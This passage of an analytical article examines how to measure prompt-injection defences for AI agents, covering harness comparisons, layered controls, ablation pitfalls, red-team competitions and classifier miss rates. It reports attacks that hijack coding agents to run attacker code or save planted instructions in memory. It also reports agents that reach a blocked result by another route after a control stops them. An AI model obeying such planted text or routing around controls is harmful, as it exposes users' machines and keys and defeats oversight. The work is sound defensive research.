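The 78% figure exaggerates how many attacks the commercial harnesses prevent, because it covers only attacks that worked the first time, and some of those succeeded partly by luck. Suppose 1,000 attacks each have a 30% chance of success in either of two identical harnesses. About 300 succeed in the first harness, and about 90 of those succeed again in the second. The second harness appears to stop 70% of them, although it offers no extra protection. Nguyen and colleagues used settings that reduce randomness in the models' output, so the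 distortion in their result is probably smaller. But the judge's labels also vary, and its second label matched its first for only 90% of runs in a control sample.

To isolate the effect of the harness, testers would have to repeat the 456 attacks in mini-SWE-agent and compare the two success rates. They would also have to try the attacks that failed the first time, because some might work in Claude Code or Codex.

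Some attacks may also have failed because GPT-4o mini struggled with the tools in the new harnesses. It completed 20.5% of the users' tasks in the repeated runs in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex, compared with 62.6% under attack in mini-SWE-agent across the full benchmark.

Fu and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they ran all ten attacks 15 times in each harness, whether or not the attacks had worked before. For GPT-5.4 mini, the ASR fell from 84.7% in mini-SWE-agent to 61.3% in Codex. For Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 98.0% to 58.7% in Claude Code. The relative reductions are 28% and 40%, far smaller than INFUSE's figure suggests.

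Part of that protection depended on how the attacker phrased the request, whereas a fixed limit on the action itself would not have. Fu and colleagues reworded three attacks that had mostly failed in the commercial harnesses, replacing explicit commands with descriptions of a routine repair. The attacks' success rates rose from between 0% and 13% to between 33% and 73%. With the reworded versions included, the average success rate over all ten attacks would be about 75% in Codex and 71% in Claude Code.

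A harness can also affect security by influencing the model's judgement, without enforcing any limit. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested coding agents on projects whose setup instructions pointed to an untrustworthy source of software. Claude Opus noticed one such attack in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in 9 of 30 runs on an identical project in GitHub's Copilot CLI. The study attributes the difference to a checkpoint in Claude Code that lets the model act on its doubts before a command runs. But Claude Sonnet noticed a variant of the attack in every run in Copilot CLI, whose prompt emphasises security, and in no runs in Claude Code.

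The ranking of harnesses can change during a task. In *AgentHazard* (2026), a Qwen coding model carried out harmful instructions over several rounds. After the first round, the attack success rate was 33.5% in Claude Code, 29.9% in OpenClaw and 23.5% in IFlow. In later rounds it rose to 48% in Claude Code, 68% in OpenClaw and 72% in IFlow, so anyone who tested only the first round would have wrongly concluded that IFlow was the safest.

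## How can a reduction be credited to one layer?

How much credit a layer deserves depends on which other layers are already in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks on the coding assistant succeed 40% of the time with no protection, 4% with training against injection, 10% with architectural controls and 2% with both:

| | Without architectural controls | With architectural controls |
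|---|---|---|
| Without training | 40% | 10% |
| With training | 4% | 2% |

Architectural controls remove 30 percentage points if the company adds them first, but only 2 if it adds them after training. Training removes 36 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes last. The two larger figures add up to 66 points, but the two layers together remove only 38 because either layer alone would stop many of the same attacks.

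### Which figure answers which decision

A company whose model already has the training should use the 2-point figure to decide whether architectural controls are worth their price. A company with no protection that can afford only one layer should compare the 30-point and 36-point reductions. A company with both layers that switches to a cheaper model without the training should expect attack success to rise by 8 points.

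Sometimes people have to divide up the whole reduction, for example to share a budget between two teams. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages a layer's contribution over every order in which the company could add the layers:

training = ½ × (40 − 4) + ½ × (10 − 2) = 22 points

architecture = ½ × (40 − 10) + ½ × (4 − 2) = 16 points

These shares add up to 38 points. However, no single change to the assistant would raise or lower attack success by 16 points, so the Shapley value is a poor guide to what to buy. For example, suppose two identical filters each cut attack success from 40% to 10% on their own, and using both also leaves it at 10%. Each filter gets 15 points of credit, but the company could remove either one without raising attack success.

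### An experiment with every combination

A factorial design is an experiment that tests every combination of layers. INFUSE didn't use one, because it tested training and architectural controls on different models. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a factorial design in a simulated nuclear power plant control room. A team of AI agents runs the plant while an attacker sends the agents messages for up to ten turns. The attack succeeds if the plant loses any of six critical safety functions, which could happen after a wrong control action.

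One layer consisted of ten policy checks in the software, including a lock on forbidden alarms. The other was a safety adviser, an extra agent that reviews the team's decisions and is therefore a model-level protection. These are the attack success rates when every agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini, with 72 sessions for each figure:

| Layers in place | Normal operation | Reactor accident |
|---|---|---|
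| Neither | 26.4% | 23.6% |
| Policy checks | 20.8% | 29.2% |
| Safety adviser | 18.1% | 40.3% |
| Both | 1.4% | 29.2% |

In normal operation, the layers seem to have strengthened each other. The policy checks removed 5.6 points on their own and 16.7 points once the adviser was in place. In the invented example, by contrast, each layer removes less when it is added second. During an accident, the adviser on its own was associated with a higher success rate, and the two layers together did no better than the policy checks alone.

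These differences are uncertain. The policy checks removed 11 more points with the adviser than without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 28. Measuring an interaction between two layers takes about four times as many runs as measuring an average effect of the same size, because an interaction is a difference between two differences.

The adviser's contribution also depended on the model it ran on. With the policy checks on in normal operation, adding an adviser cut attack success from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT-5.4 mini, but success rose from 33.3% to 43.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the logs, the Haiku adviser approved many requests from attackers posing as someone in authority, while the GPT-5.4 mini adviser rejected the same requests. This may explain the rise, though it could also be chance. The adviser used the same model as the agents it was checking, so a message that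 misled the agents could also mislead the adviser.

### Layers that fail on the same attacks

If two layers each fail on 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, both fail on 1%. But suppose a fifth of attacks are hard to stop and have a 50% chance of beating each layer, while the rest beat neither. Each layer still fails on 10% of attacks, but both fail on 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, which is five times the estimate based on independence.

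In general, if a and b are the chances that a particular attack beats each layer, then

P(both fail) = average of a × average of b + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive when the attacks that tend to beat one layer also tend to beat the other. It is 4 percentage points in this example. It can also be negative, as when one group of attacks beats only the first layer and another group beats only the second, so the layers never fail together. Testing each layer separately gives the two averages but not the covariance.

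In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that a probabilistic approach is valid for security, and that basic insights from reliability and safety modelling apply there too. They discuss how independence between layers of defence helps, and what limits the benefit of using different layers. Because different layers may not fail independently, an engineer who adds a second one shouldn't simply multiply the two failure rates.

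In the invented two-by-two table, the failures of training and architectural controls are partly correlated. Training alone leaves a tenth of successful attacks and the controls alone leave a quarter, so if they failed independently, the attack success rate with both would be 1%, but it is 2%. The controls remove 75% of successful attacks without training and 50% with it.

Training and a sandbox have different weaknesses, which should limit how often they fail together. The main exceptions are attacks that stay within the assistant's ordinary work, such as a planted page that recommends a corrupted package, because these can get past both.

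Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models to measure how much the models' vulnerabilities overlap. The attacks succeeded 17, 13, 18 and 17 times. Fifty sessions succeeded against at least one model, and none succeeded against all four. With no overlap, 65 sessions would have succeeded against at least one model, and with independent failures, about 55. The models' failures therefore overlapped about as much as would be expected if they were independent, or slightly more, although the researchers describe the vulnerabilities as nearly disjoint.

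Independence is still valuable. If every action had needed approval from all four models, none of these attacks would have succeeded, assuming each model behaved on the panel as it did alone. But an attacker who adapted to the whole panel could make the models' failures more correlated.

### Recording what stopped each attack

A tester who can't test every combination can instead record where each attack stopped. Han did this with three agents (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code), each running on five models. In each of three attacks, another agent sent the target a task intended to make it install a program that the attacker could control. Han ran each attack 20 times on every pairing of agent and model, for 900 runs in all.

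| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model stopped partway | 124 | 13.8% |
| The agent's software blocked the act | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

An AI judge classified each attack twice. Its two answers agreed 89.6% of the time, and a person settled the remaining cases.

In one attack on OpenClaw running Kimi K2.7 Code, the model never refused outright, but no attempt succeeded. The same attack on Claude Code with the same model succeeded every time. The attack success rate alone would not have shown that OpenClaw's software made the difference.

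In the table, the model gets the first chance to stop every attack, so the results understate what the software could do alone. The software faced the full harmful act in only 325 cases and blocked 82 (25%). If it blocked the same share of all 900 attacks, it would stop about 227 by itself. Its actual rate on the other attacks is unknown because the model stopped them first. A tester could measure it by substituting a model that always obeys the attacker.

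After a control blocked an action, the model often tried to achieve the same result another way. For instance, when Hermes refused to write a file with one tool, the model wrote it through the terminal. A control that covers only one of several routes may therefore block many individual actions but stop few attacks.

Knowing where an attack stopped also doesn't show what caused it to stop. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time against Hermes, 24% against OpenClaw and 45% against Claude Code, although all three used the same five models. Hermes prefaces messages from other agents with a warning telling the model to treat them as untrusted, while OpenClaw adds only a neutral label and Claude Code adds nothing.

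Han then replaced Hermes's warning with a neutral sentence for one combination of attack and model, and the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 60%. Classifying runs by the four outcomes credits the original refusals to the model, even though the model refused so often only because the harness had added the warning. Han chose the combination on which the three agents had differed most, so the warning's effect is probably smaller for other combinations.

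### Attacks with two stages

Some attacks have to succeed twice, which lets a tester see which stage a defence affects. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, studied planted instructions that an agent saves in its memory or its list of scheduled tasks and follows in a later session. They call these carryover attacks. The overall success rate is

P(success) = P(the agent saves the instruction) × P(the agent later acts on it, given that it saved it)

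With no defence, an agent running on GLM-5 saved the attacker's instruction as a scheduled task in 12 of 30 tests (40%) and later acted on it every time. When general principles in the system prompt told the agent to be careful with saved information, the saving rate fell to 3.3%. The agent still acted on 100% of the instructions it saved, so the whole reduction came from the saving stage. However, the 100% figure with the defence is based on a single saved instruction.

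When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same principles, it saved none of the instructions. That stopped the attacks but left no way to measure whether the principles would also have prevented the agent from acting on saved instructions. With Qwen3-235B, however, the principles raised the overall success rate of attacks that used instructions saved in memory from 52.8% to 72.2%.

Two other text-based defences, including one that marked saved information as untrusted, also acted mainly on the saving stage. Xu and colleagues conclude that agents also need controls in the surrounding software. The study did not test a limit on where a scheduled task can send data, which would apply at the second stage.

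### What it means to switch a layer off

Researchers often measure a layer's contribution by ablation, switching the layer off and counting the attacks that get through. The result can depend on what happens to the inputs the layer would have checked. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, show this with BARBICAN, a gateway from their research group that screens an agent's tool calls.

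BARBICAN's early stages settle the clear cases and send borderline inputs to a classifier. In a test with 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, the classifier received 7,453 inputs, of which 96.8% were malicious. The researchers modified the classifier in several ways and counted how many of the gateway's final decisions changed.

| Change to the classifier | Final decisions changed |
|---|---|
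| Switched off, with its inputs allowed unless a later check blocks them | 674 |
| Switched off, with its inputs left unresolved | 135 |
| Switched off, with its inputs treated as malicious | 12 |
| Answer fixed at "malicious" | 12 |
| Answer fixed at "harmless" | 140 |

The first three rows each switch the classifier off in a reasonable way, but the largest result is 56 times the smallest. BARBICAN normally blocks any input that remains unresolved. In the first row, switching off the classifier also stopped this rule from applying, so most of the 674 changes came from losing the rule.

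In a method the researchers call substitution, they fix the classifier's answer and leave the rest of the gateway in place. Switching between the two fixed answers changes the gateway's decision on 152 inputs, all of them attacks, and the classifier can't affect the decision on any other input. A perfect classifier in this position could therefore do no better than one that always answers "malicious".

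This limit explains why repairing a fault in how the classifier split text into units led the gateway to catch 41 fewer attacks. After the repair, the classifier had an 86% chance of rating a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, up from 39%. But it also labeled inputs "harmless" more often, and the only inputs that label could release were attacks.

A stronger classifier, PromptGuard 2, changed only 16 decisions in the same position. It correctly recognised 202 harmless inputs, but the gateway's other rules blocked them anyway. PromptGuard 2 changed 1,015 decisions when the researchers moved it to an earlier stage, where it helped decide which inputs were borderline. Testing the classifier alone would not have predicted this difference.

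Switching a layer off isn't always misleading. The researchers simulated a second gateway from public classifiers, in which about 48% of the borderline inputs were malicious. The classifier made 519 more correct decisions than the better of the two fixed answers, and switching it off gave results similar in size to fixing its answer. Switching a layer off is most misleading when earlier stages pass it almost nothing but attacks, or when other rules override its answers.

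Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also examined 19 published multi-layer defences. Sixteen measured the layers by removing or isolating them, but only one fully explained what happened to a removed layer's inputs, and none tried fixed answers. They recommend reporting what share of the inputs reaching a layer are attacks, how the tester switched the layer off, and the results with each fixed answer.

The same precautions apply to agents. When Jing removed the sandbox from an agent, this also removed a rule that refused requests for wider access. A tester could instead keep the policy checker running and make it approve every call, which would leave logging, error messages and the other rules unchanged.

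### When one control hides another

Adding one layer at a time can mislead too. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, ran an automated scanner against four simulated applications. The scanner reported 40 weaknesses in the application with no defences, 25 in the one with a filter for known attack phrases, and 6 in the one with usage limits, including a maximum number of requests per second. It reported none in the last application, which had the filter, the limits and two further controls.

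The cap on requests per second rejected many of the scanner's messages only because they came too fast, including attacks the cap was never meant to stop. The usage limits therefore may not deserve credit for the 34 weaknesses they seemed to remove. When Maiorano sent a separate set of 60 attack prompts slowly enough to stay under the cap, the usage limits blocked none of them. A real attacker could get the same result by waiting between requests.

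The filter was also fragile, blocking 10% of the 60 prompts in their original wording but only 2% of paraphrased versions. A version with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same filter blocked the same shares. Maiorano did not test the model without the filter, so this result doesn't show that the model's training was useless.

The experiment also didn't include an application with only the filter and the usage limits, so it can't show how those two interact. Maiorano notes that a full factorial design would fix this but needs 2^k configurations for k layers, which is 1,024 for ten. With many layers, testers can run a selected fraction of the combinations and assume that most of the complicated interactions are small.

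### Differences that no layer caused

Two runs of a benchmark can differ even when the agent, attack and defence are the same. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found one cause in the ASB benchmark. Its code lists an agent's tools in an order that depends on the hash seed, a number Python normally picks at random each time it starts.

The researchers ran seven models on 400 attacks and changed only this seed. Up to 17% of one model's results changed, but its overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 points because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Repeating a run with the same seed on the same server gave identical results, so a tester who always used one seed would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

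Fixing the order of the tools doesn't make the test neutral. With Llama 3.1 8B, 118 of the 400 attacks succeeded when the tools were in reverse alphabetical order and 193 when they were in alphabetical order. The names of ASB's attack tools all start with a capital letter, which the computer sorts before the lower-case names of the legitimate tools. Alphabetical order therefore put the attacker's tool at the top of the list, and this model tended to choose tools near the top.

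Bounite and Iklassov propose a framework called TARE, which credits a defence with an effect only if irrelevant details could not have produced it. In its strictest test, the tester runs the agent with and without the defence, changes the seed in each case, and measures the share of results that change. If these shares are m₁ and m₂, the difference in attack success must satisfy

|difference| > m₁ + m₂

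for both seeds. This guards against the worst case, in which every changed result counts against the defence.

Prompt Sandwiching, one of the three defences tested, lowered attack success against Llama 3.1 8B by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another. Changing the seed altered 59 results without the defence and 44 with it, so the threshold for crediting the defence was their sum, 103 in 400, or 25.8 points. Both reductions were far below it. Across 18 combinations of defence and model, only five effects passed this test, and one of the defences reduced attack success for one model but increased it for another.

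Many published effects are small enough to be in doubt. ASB reports 39 effects of the same three defences on other models, each measured once, and 32 of them are 5 points or less.

Even a large, reliable reduction can have an unwelcome cause, such as the agent no longer using its tools. A warning placed around the user's task cut attack success against Mistral Nemo by about 25 points, easily enough to pass the test. But in 69% of the attacks it stopped, the agent made no tool call at all, so much of the reduction came from inactivity. The share of cases in which the agent used any tool fell from 94.6% to 40.8%.

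Technical failures can also look like security. In four runs, the server rejected every request because of a formatting problem, so the model never saw an attack, but ASB still reported an attack success rate of 0% for each run. Testers can avoid this by recording failed runs separately and reporting how often the agent acted.

Model-based reviewers are sensitive to irrelevant details too. In one experiment, seven models decided whether to approve or block 98 proposed actions. When only the order of the evidence changed, six of the models changed their decision on between 17% and 91% of the actions. A test that always presents the evidence in one order could give such a reviewer too much or too little credit.

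### Running the same attacks twice

In a paired test, the tester runs the same attacks on every configuration and compares the results attack by attack. Only attacks whose outcome changes when a layer is added provide evidence of that layer's effect. McNemar's test, a standard method, checks whether more of these outcomes change in one direction than in the other.

In the invented example, adding architectural controls to the trained assistant lowers attack success from 4% to 2%. If each configuration faces its own random sample of attacks, detecting this difference with 80% probability takes about 1,140 attacks per configuration, or 2,280 runs. If both configurations instead face the same attacks, and the controls stop half of the successful ones without causing new successes, about 400 attacks, or 800 runs, are enough.

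Pairing helps because some attacks are much harder to stop than others. With separate samples, one configuration may happen to face more of the hard ones. If b is the share of attacks that succeed only without the controls, and c is the share that succeed only with them, the variance of the measured difference over n attacks is

[b + c − (b − c)²] / n

Here b is 2% and c is 0%. If the agent's behaviour varies a lot between runs, more results change in both directions, so b + c grows and the advantage shrinks. The advantage disappears when an attack's result in one configuration doesn't help predict its result in the other.

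Bounite and Iklassov also ran a paired test. They drew eight new random tool orders and ran the agent under each one, with and without Prompt Sandwiching. The attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B was lower with the defence under all eight orders, by 4.8 points on average. If the defence had no effect, all eight differences would have the same sign less than 1% of the time. The strict test had not credited this defence because that test guards against the worst possible combination of details, whereas the paired test checks for a consistent effect across randomly drawn orders.

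Pairing is harder when the attacker adapts. In the factorial part of NRT-Bench, an attacking model wrote new messages in response to each team of agents, and attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. When both models received the same recorded messages, the rates were 11.4% and 8.7%. The large gap had disappeared, and the small difference in the other direction could be chance. The two tests used different selections of attacks, so adaptation may not be the only reason the results changed.

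Replaying a fixed recording makes the comparison precise, but the attacker can't respond to a defence. To keep the precision while letting the attacker adapt, testers can give all four configurations in a two-by-two experiment the same attack goals instead of the same messages. Each configuration would have the same starting files and face the same number of attempts, and the attacker would adapt to each one separately. The comparison would still account for some goals being easier than others, and it would not favour a layer merely because the attacks were written for an agent without it.

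## What can red-team data from agents support?

Red teams can prove that an attack works, and under strict conditions their results can show which of two defences is more effective. But a company can't use those results to predict how often real attackers will try, or what a successful attack will cost. The largest sets of red-team data on agents come from public competitions, where even the headline success rate depends on what the organisers count.

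### One competition, several success rates

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a three-week competition on the security company Gray Swan's platform. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking agents running on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a graphical interface. Participants wrote text for a single place that an attacker might control, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

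Participants could see the agent's response to each attempt before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The second rate is four times the first because participants didn't submit most of their failed attempts.

The choice of measure also changes how far apart two models seem to be:

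| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that did harm and hid it | 0.5% | 8.5% | 17 |
| Attempts that did harm, hidden or not | about 2% | about 16% | about 8 |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 35% | 100% | about 3 |

These were the most and least resistant of the 13 models by the first measure, which Dziemian and colleagues use for their ranking. The second measure is closer to a company's losses, because a company whose agent sends away a deployment key has lost the key even if the agent then reports it. The third, which leaves out four scenarios from a trial round, matters most against a patient attacker with one particular goal.

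### Attackers who pick their own targets

The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the exact attack success rates. Participants could switch between models and scenarios, and a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. But the organisers hid the models' names, so participants couldn't use reputation to pick an easy target. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often against models with more attackers.

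The reported margins of error are probably too small. For agents that call tools, the success rate was 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow assumes that the attempts are independent, but one person trying the same idea 200 times provides far less evidence than 200 people each trying their own.

Participants also knew more than most real attackers would. They saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, not as a measure of how often real attacks succeed.

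The bound applies only to attackers about as skilled as the participants, and the participants could not follow up after the agent's reply. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to attack. The rule about hiding the harm made successful attacks harder, because it excluded attacks that did damage openly.

The competition also cannot measure how much either kind of protection contributes. One of the 13 models was Meta-SecAlign, but the Llama model it is based on was not tested. The organisers did not compare agents with and without a sandbox.

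### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 of these attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

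Attacks collected against a weak model will tend to make a strong model look almost invulnerable. Only 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, but most of the set was collected against less resistant models. Its rate would probably have been higher if more of the attacks had been collected against strong models.

Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them against the same model they had first succeeded against, so one recorded success doesn't show that an attack works reliably.

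### A larger competition a year earlier

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition on the same platform, with almost 2,000 participants, 22 models and 44 scenarios. Participants beat every model in every type of scenario, and more than 62,000 of their about 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

Indirect prompt injections had success rates of 27.1% in 2025 and 3.2% in the later competition, but we can't tell from these rates whether agents became more secure. The 2025 figure is a share of user sessions, not of attempts. Across all types of attack, attacks in 2025 succeeded in 12.7% of sessions and about 3.4% of attempts, which implies between three and four attempts per session. The later competition also used newer models and different scenarios, and usually required the attack to stay hidden.

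The 2025 results do allow a comparison between outsiders and malicious users. Instructions typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for instructions planted in outside content. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2% for typed instructions and 36.8% for planted ones. Participants chose which route to try, so part of the gap may come from differences in the scenarios or in their skill. Still, a company that measured only how well its agent refuses malicious users could badly underestimate the risk from planted text.

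The organisers also selected 4,700 of the attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, most models came close to 100%.

### Two conditions for comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates (ASRs). They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying quantity, just as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates the rate for a wider group of patients. To define that quantity, a tester must specify what counts as success, what goals attackers have, what conditions they work under, and how to combine repeated attempts at the same goal.

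The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival among patients who took a new drug with three-year survival among those who didn't would be a poor test of the drug. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a well-known study of jailbreaks, which reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study's own method got 392 responses to each harmful request, from which a scoring model picked the best, while the rival got one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses.

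The second condition, measurement validity, is that each ASR measures the quantity it stands for. Poorly chosen test cases can undermine this. For example, one widely used set of "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable reading of the rules.

Errors by the judge are another threat. If α is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

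measured ASR = tα + f(1 − α)

Two systems with the same true attack success rate (α) can have different measured attack success rates (ASRs) if the judge makes different errors on each. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the measured ASRs are 60% and 46%, because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on the first system and misses more successes on the second.

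### Applying the conditions to a sandbox and a trained model

Suppose a company wants to know whether a sandbox or training against prompt injection better protects its coding assistant. It needs to measure the same quantity for both, such as the chance that an attacker who knows the defence can extract the deployment key within 100 attempts. Neither the share of injected prompts that the trained model obeys nor the share of harmful commands that the sandbox blocks measures that chance.

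The choice of attacker goals matters more when comparing a sandbox with a trained model than when comparing two trained models. A sandbox may block every attempt to send data to an unknown server but no attempt to corrupt a file in the project folder, so a tester could make it look perfect or useless by choosing only one of these goals. The trained model's attack success rate (ASR) depends more on the attacker's wording and persistence than on the goal. Testers therefore have to use the same goals for both defences, in proportions that match the company's concerns.

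The judge's errors can also bias the comparison in favour of one defence. In an invented example, the true ASR is 5% with either defence, and the judge correctly labels 90% of real successes in both tests. It wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes for the trained model but 30% for the sandboxed agent, because it sometimes counts a harmful command as a success even though the sandbox blocked it. The measured ASRs are then 6.4% for training and 33% for the sandbox.

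Checking whether the key actually reached the attacker would avoid this error. The comparison should also be at equal utility.

### No successes in 720 attempts

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 attempts against each Claude model in Claude Code's auto mode failed, but those attempts covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times.

If n independent attempts all fail, the highest true success rate that remains plausible, with 95% confidence, is

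1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives an upper bound of 0.4% for 720 attempts. If a scenario's ten runs always end the same way, repeating it adds no information, so n is 72 and the upper bound is 4.1%. Between these extremes, a standard correction divides 720 by 1 + 9ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With a ρ of 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent runs, and the bound is 2.3%. ρ can't be estimated from this test because every run had the same result.

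Even the 4.1% bound applies only to attacks like those in the sample, which were all tuned to the older Claude Opus 4.7. If the newer models are harder to attack, the 2026 competition results suggest that many of these attacks would have failed against them anyway.

In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes an attack designed specifically for Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. A user asked Claude Code to summarise a website, and the agent ran the attacker's code on the user's machine. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main version of the attack worked in three of five runs. A second version worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another.

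In total, ten of the 15 runs succeeded, or 67%. If all three versions are equally reliable, the 95% confidence interval is 38% to 88%. In The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger calls the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

The commissioned test and Rehberger's experiment are consistent with each other. Trajectory Labs estimated an average success rate over attacks prepared in advance, while Rehberger measured how reliably one attack works once somebody has developed it. The 0% from Trajectory Labs is relevant to attackers who reuse injections written for other models, but Rehberger's 67% is more relevant to a determined attacker. Adding his runs to the 720 for Opus 5 would give an ASR of 1.4%, which describes neither kind of attacker.

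### What the test showed about auto mode itself

The commissioned test also provides little evidence that auto mode reduces risk. Anthropic reports that with permission checks off and no additional safeguards, its latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09% on the same attacks. If that average covers three models with 720 attempts each, it amounts to two successes. The models resisted so many attacks on their own that auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, and a fall from two successes to none could easily be chance.

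A separate exercise tested auto mode's classifier more directly. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

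Because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to the second set, the improvement there is good evidence that the changes help against new attacks. The 7% still depends on Apollo's choice of attacks, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the miss rate in real use.

When Rehberger reported the attack, Anthropic told him auto mode was working as designed. By his paraphrase, the company called it a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. He recommends an isolated environment with limits on outgoing traffic. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability. Running Rehberger's attack inside such a sandbox, and counting how often the attacker's code does any damage, would show how much protection users get for that effort.

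### Thousands of copies of the same attack

A large number of attacks can contain surprisingly little information. Zorz (November 2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on more attacks were easier to hijack. The underlying research is in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small Qwen model on 560 combinations of user task and attacker goal. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the combinations and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set of injections and attacked both copies with three methods that had not been used in training either copy.

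Under the most successful of the three methods, the copy trained on the larger collection gave way in 47.5% of cases and the other copy in 27.5%. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a Llama model and a second training method:

| Model and training method | Worst ASR after training on PISmith's attacks | Worst ASR after training on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 47.5% (19 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
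| Llama, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 25.0% (10 of 40) |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 20.0% (8 of 40) | 15.0% (6 of 40) |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 12.5% (5 of 40) | 15.0% (6 of 40) |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but three of the four differences amount to only one or two cases. The largest difference, 20 percentage points, has a rough 95% confidence interval from −1 to 41 points. Zorz adds that the researchers chose these 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. The results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't necessarily improve the defence, though they only weakly suggest that it makes the defence worse.

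He and colleagues suggest the attackers kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these features respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had noticed that it could satisfy its variety features by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To test this explanation, He and colleagues used a language model to describe how each successful injection redirected the agent. They built a dictionary of basic strategies from these descriptions, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the dictionary explained attacks from an unrelated source. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on the Qwen model. PISmith's score stopped improving after the first two of nine stages, although PISmith kept collecting successful attacks. An attacker rewarded for finding new strategies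 reached about 0.60. A language model assigned these scores, so they are only a rough guide to variety.

Duplicates affect measurement as well as training. Suppose that 10,000 attacks all fail against an agent, but they use only 20 strategies, and all versions of a strategy succeed or fail together. The attacks then count as only 20 independent attempts, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is 14% rather than 0.03%.

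The competitions have the same problem. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, and they say they don't know how best to handle repeated use of one strategy. Among the attacks they reran, 63 successes came from one participant's versions of a single template, which presents the agent's situation as a simulation. The template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

Successes in the competition accumulated at a fairly steady rate until the end. Participants may have kept finding new weaknesses, or they may have kept applying the same few templates to new scenarios. A count of new strategies per week would help distinguish these explanations.

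### How often do real attackers try?

Public evidence of real attacks on agents consists mostly of observed attempts and individual incidents, such as the theft of Cline's publishing credentials. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reports prompt injections on real web pages. Such observations show that attackers are trying, but calculating an attack rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of pages that agents read.

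A company with an injection classifier could try to estimate the rate from its alarms. If a is the share of documents that the classifier flags, d its detection rate and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of documents that are malicious = (a − f) / (d − f)

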